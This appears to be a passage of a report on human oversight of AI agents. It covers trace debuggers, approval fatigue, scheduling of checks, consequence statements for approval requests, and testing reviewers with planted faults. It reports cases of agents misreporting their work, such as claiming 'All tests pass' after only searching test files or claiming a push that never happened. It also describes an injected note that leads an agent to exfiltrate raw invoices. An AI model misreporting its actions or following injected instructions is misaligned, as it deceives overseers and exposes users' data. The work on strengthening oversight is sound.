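*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) tested a debugger for coding agents on twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used the debugger and half read raw logs in a text editor. The debugger hardly improved their understanding of a run (67% against 64% on 14 questions). It seemed to help more with finding bugs in the agent's own program, where its users succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the others in 2 of 12. Debugger users were also less frustrated (2.4 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale).

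Hutter and Pradel describe the difference as statistically significant for both bug-finding tasks, but this is doubtful. On each task, three of five attempts succeeded against one of six, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.24. In one of the bugs, a tool reported that it had changed a file when the file had not changed. The log contained only the success message, while the debugger displayed the actual state of the code after each step. A payment record beside each refund call would similarly let the shop see whether the refund had gone through.

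*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the least encouraging evidence. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, with twelve people in each. In the first, participants used its normal display, which lists every step with summaries in between. Eight of the twelve wanted to do other work while the agent ran. On a question about the price of aquarium passes for a family, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained two.

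The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart of the agent's process helped people least in finding errors, and a list of the task's requirements helped most. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A tidy process diagram may therefore mislead reviewers, since a refund run can follow L P C R E and still pay the wrong amount.

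For the last study the team combined what had worked into a new interface and compared it with the original. They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations:

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy | 0.18 (no meaningful improvement) |
| Confidence in the agent when the person had missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

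With twelve participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But a display that makes people more confident in their wrong answers may serve a team worse than a clumsy log, because confident reviewers have less reason to recheck them.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 people understood a model's written reasoning better, and with less effort, when it was shown as diagrams. However, the reasoning itself may omit what influenced the agent's choice.

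Reviewers also read traces selectively. Yan and colleagues gave VibeTrace to eight expert users and found that they typically began with the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant part, and opened the details only there. A display should therefore take the reviewer straight from an alert to the events that triggered it.

### What agents' summaries leave out

Many people read the agent's own message about what it has done instead of the log or a diagram. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared such messages with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions.

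On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a low figure was inevitable and isn't a fault in itself. The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct from each report which kinds of action the agent had taken, and it scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports were almost equally complete whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a less complete report doesn't indicate a problem.

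When an agent did what it had said it would do, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse because it used only six broad kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and it can't show whether a report was false. Still, it means that reports are least useful as a guide to the log in runs where the agent changed course.

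Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log, but their method failed. The language model that judged the claims accepted 67% of a sample of 99, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%, so they draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure. The individual cases are still useful. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, and another said it had pushed its changes but had never issued the command.

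In the refund example, an agent that followed L P R E might report "I confirmed the details and refunded €30". A reviewer's screen could link "refunded" to the payment record and "confirmed" to the customer's message. If no such message exists, the screen should show that it is missing alongside the agent's report.

### Approving actions one at a time

The most common way to involve a person is to have the agent ask before it acts. If it asks too often, people stop reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The problem is older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that few people pay attention to the permission screens of phone apps, and that people tend to accept a consent box if it looks like familiar boilerplate. It also cites a field study of browser warnings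 whose effect depended strongly on their design, so people don't inevitably learn to ignore warnings.

Usage data for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives mixed evidence on whether users become less careful with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

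The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes the extra freedom and describes the rise in interventions as small. The numbers aren't enough to settle the matter. Experienced users may set longer tasks, which leave more room for interruption in each turn, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Most importantly, the data includes no count of faults that users missed.

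Asking people to approve every action tires them, but never asking is risky, so the agent has to choose when to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes and found a recurring pattern in which the person checks the result, finds the faulty step, corrects it, and has the agent redo everything after it. An error that nobody notices until the end can therefore waste a lot of work.

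A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, every step has a 3% chance of error, and a check takes 30 seconds and always finds an error. If a check fails, the agent repeats all the steps since the previous check. Checking after every *k* steps then takes, in expectation,

(30 / *k*) × (20*k* + 30) / 0.97ᵏ seconds

That comes to about 26 minutes with either a check after every step or a single check at the end, but 15 minutes with a check after every six steps.

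Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model from the pattern they observed and tested its schedule of intermediate checks on 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. However, such a model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. A refund to the wrong customer may be impossible to reverse, so someone has to check a refund before the agent issues it, even if that takes longer.

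An agent could also ask a person only when it is unsure. *Does confidence gating work?* describes a small test of 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their stated confidence was useful on structured questions but had little value on software engineering tasks. A fixed rule about which actions need approval is safer, because a refund agent that mistakes "please refund me" for a confirmation may be confident enough not to ask.

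### Showing the consequence of a whole sequence

Even an attentive person can't judge a request from the proposed action alone if the fault lies in earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless.

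They compared four ways of presenting such requests. The plain prompt briefly described the action, and a fuller version added the exact tool arguments. The chronological log added the user's original instruction and every earlier event. Their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events behind it. The ledger didn't tell the reviewer whether the action broke the rule.

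Eighty unpaid volunteers, twenty for each design, made twelve decisions each. Half of the requests were malicious.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

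Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. The further gain from organising it is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether they had the log or the statement.

The table also shows that people wrongly refused more legitimate requests when they saw the consequence statement. If only 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved exactly as in the study, replacing the plain prompt with the consequence statement would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals but add about 580 wrongful refusals. People would probably behave differently, because someone who sees a bad request once a day is likely to be less suspicious than someone who sees one every minute. Hossain and colleagues expect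 habituation to be the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and suggest testing it.

A statement's accuracy also depends on the program that produces it. In a separate test, their monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When they used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, one small model's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs, and the harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the gate blocked many more legitimate actions, and only 77% of the harmless tasks finished. They suggest letting the gate decide the clear cases and sending the unknown ones to a person with a note of what is missing.

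### Which refund alerts should interrupt someone

The shop can divide the work the same way. An alert should interrupt a person only if a program can't settle the case and the person can still change the result. Everything else can go to the gate or wait for a regular review.

| Situation | What the system does | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refund proposed with no confirmation | The gate refuses and tells the agent to ask the customer | A weekly count |
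| Customer's reply is unclear | The gate holds the refund and interrupts a reviewer | The agent's question and the reply, word for word, with the order and amount |
| Second refund proposed, first payment succeeded | The gate refuses | A weekly count |
| Second refund proposed, first payment's status unknown | The gate holds the refund and interrupts a reviewer | Both calls, the timeout and the latest payment record |
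| Two payments already made | The system interrupts a reviewer at once | Both payment records and a way to reverse one |
| No email after a refund | The harness sends a standard email | A weekly list |
| Second lookup, or confirmation before policy check | Nothing | Nothing, or a monthly chart |

In 10,000 runs like those in the log, about 1,200 would attempt a refund without a confirmation and 200 would attempt a second refund. The gate can refuse all 1,200. If the payment record resolved nine in ten of the second-refund cases, only 20 would reach a person. The weekly count of refusals still matters, because a sudden rise may mean somebody has changed the prompt.

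The screen should show one sentence beside each interruption describing the consequence of the proposed action, such as "This would refund €30 on order 1043; the customer confirmed a refund on order 1042." The sentence must come from the recorded calls and messages, not from the agent's own account, and should link to them. If the harness can't find a confirmation because the recording omits messages, the screen should show that messages are missing, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake a gap in the record for a fault by the agent.

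The reviewer also needs the power to act. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises designs that treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent. These users risk taking the blame for failures that others caused. A reviewer at the shop faces the same risk if they can approve refunds but can't refuse or reverse them, or if they have a target of 60 decisions an hour.

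People who read only the runs that raise alerts won't see the harmful runs that the rules miss. In the 10,000-run example, 30 harmful runs raise no alert. They make up about 0.4% of the runs without an alert, so a random sample of 200 such runs has a 57% chance of including at least one harmful run. It is therefore worth reading a sample regularly, but finding no harmful runs in one sample is only weak evidence that the rules miss none.

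### Testing the reviewers

The shop can test its reviewers by planting cases whose correct answer it already knows. It might copy an old run, change the order number in the customer's confirmation, link the copy to a test payment account, and put it in the review queue. Reviewers should know that the queue contains such cases, but not which ones they are.

The planted cases have to include harmless runs, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every fault. They should also include silent faults. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that a test made up only of timeouts and error messages would overstate how well reviewers detect faults. Some cases should pair a correct run with a wrong consequence statement, or a faulty run with a reassuring one, to find out whether reviewers open the evidence or just trust the statement. Hossain and colleagues recommend this test but haven't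 yet run it.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 67% to 89%. The shop has only 20 real interruptions a month, so planting 50 faults at once would make faults seem common, which would probably make the reviewers more alert than usual. It would do better to plant a few each month and pool the results. Asking for a confidence rating with each decision takes little effort and would show whether the reviewers feel confident even when they miss a fault, as the people Dissanayake and colleagues tested often did.

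### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For most remote biometric identification, at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

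Like the logging duties in Article 12, these obligations don't apply yet, and they will probably never apply to a shop's refund agent. The Article doesn't set a detection rate or require anyone to measure one. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules are written with little regard for whether people can meet them at each decision.

Making people aware of automation bias may also be the wrong goal. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already knew that they were accepting an agent's work without checking it, and called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. That person would have learned nothing new from a warning about automation bias, but a planted fault could have shown them what they were missing.
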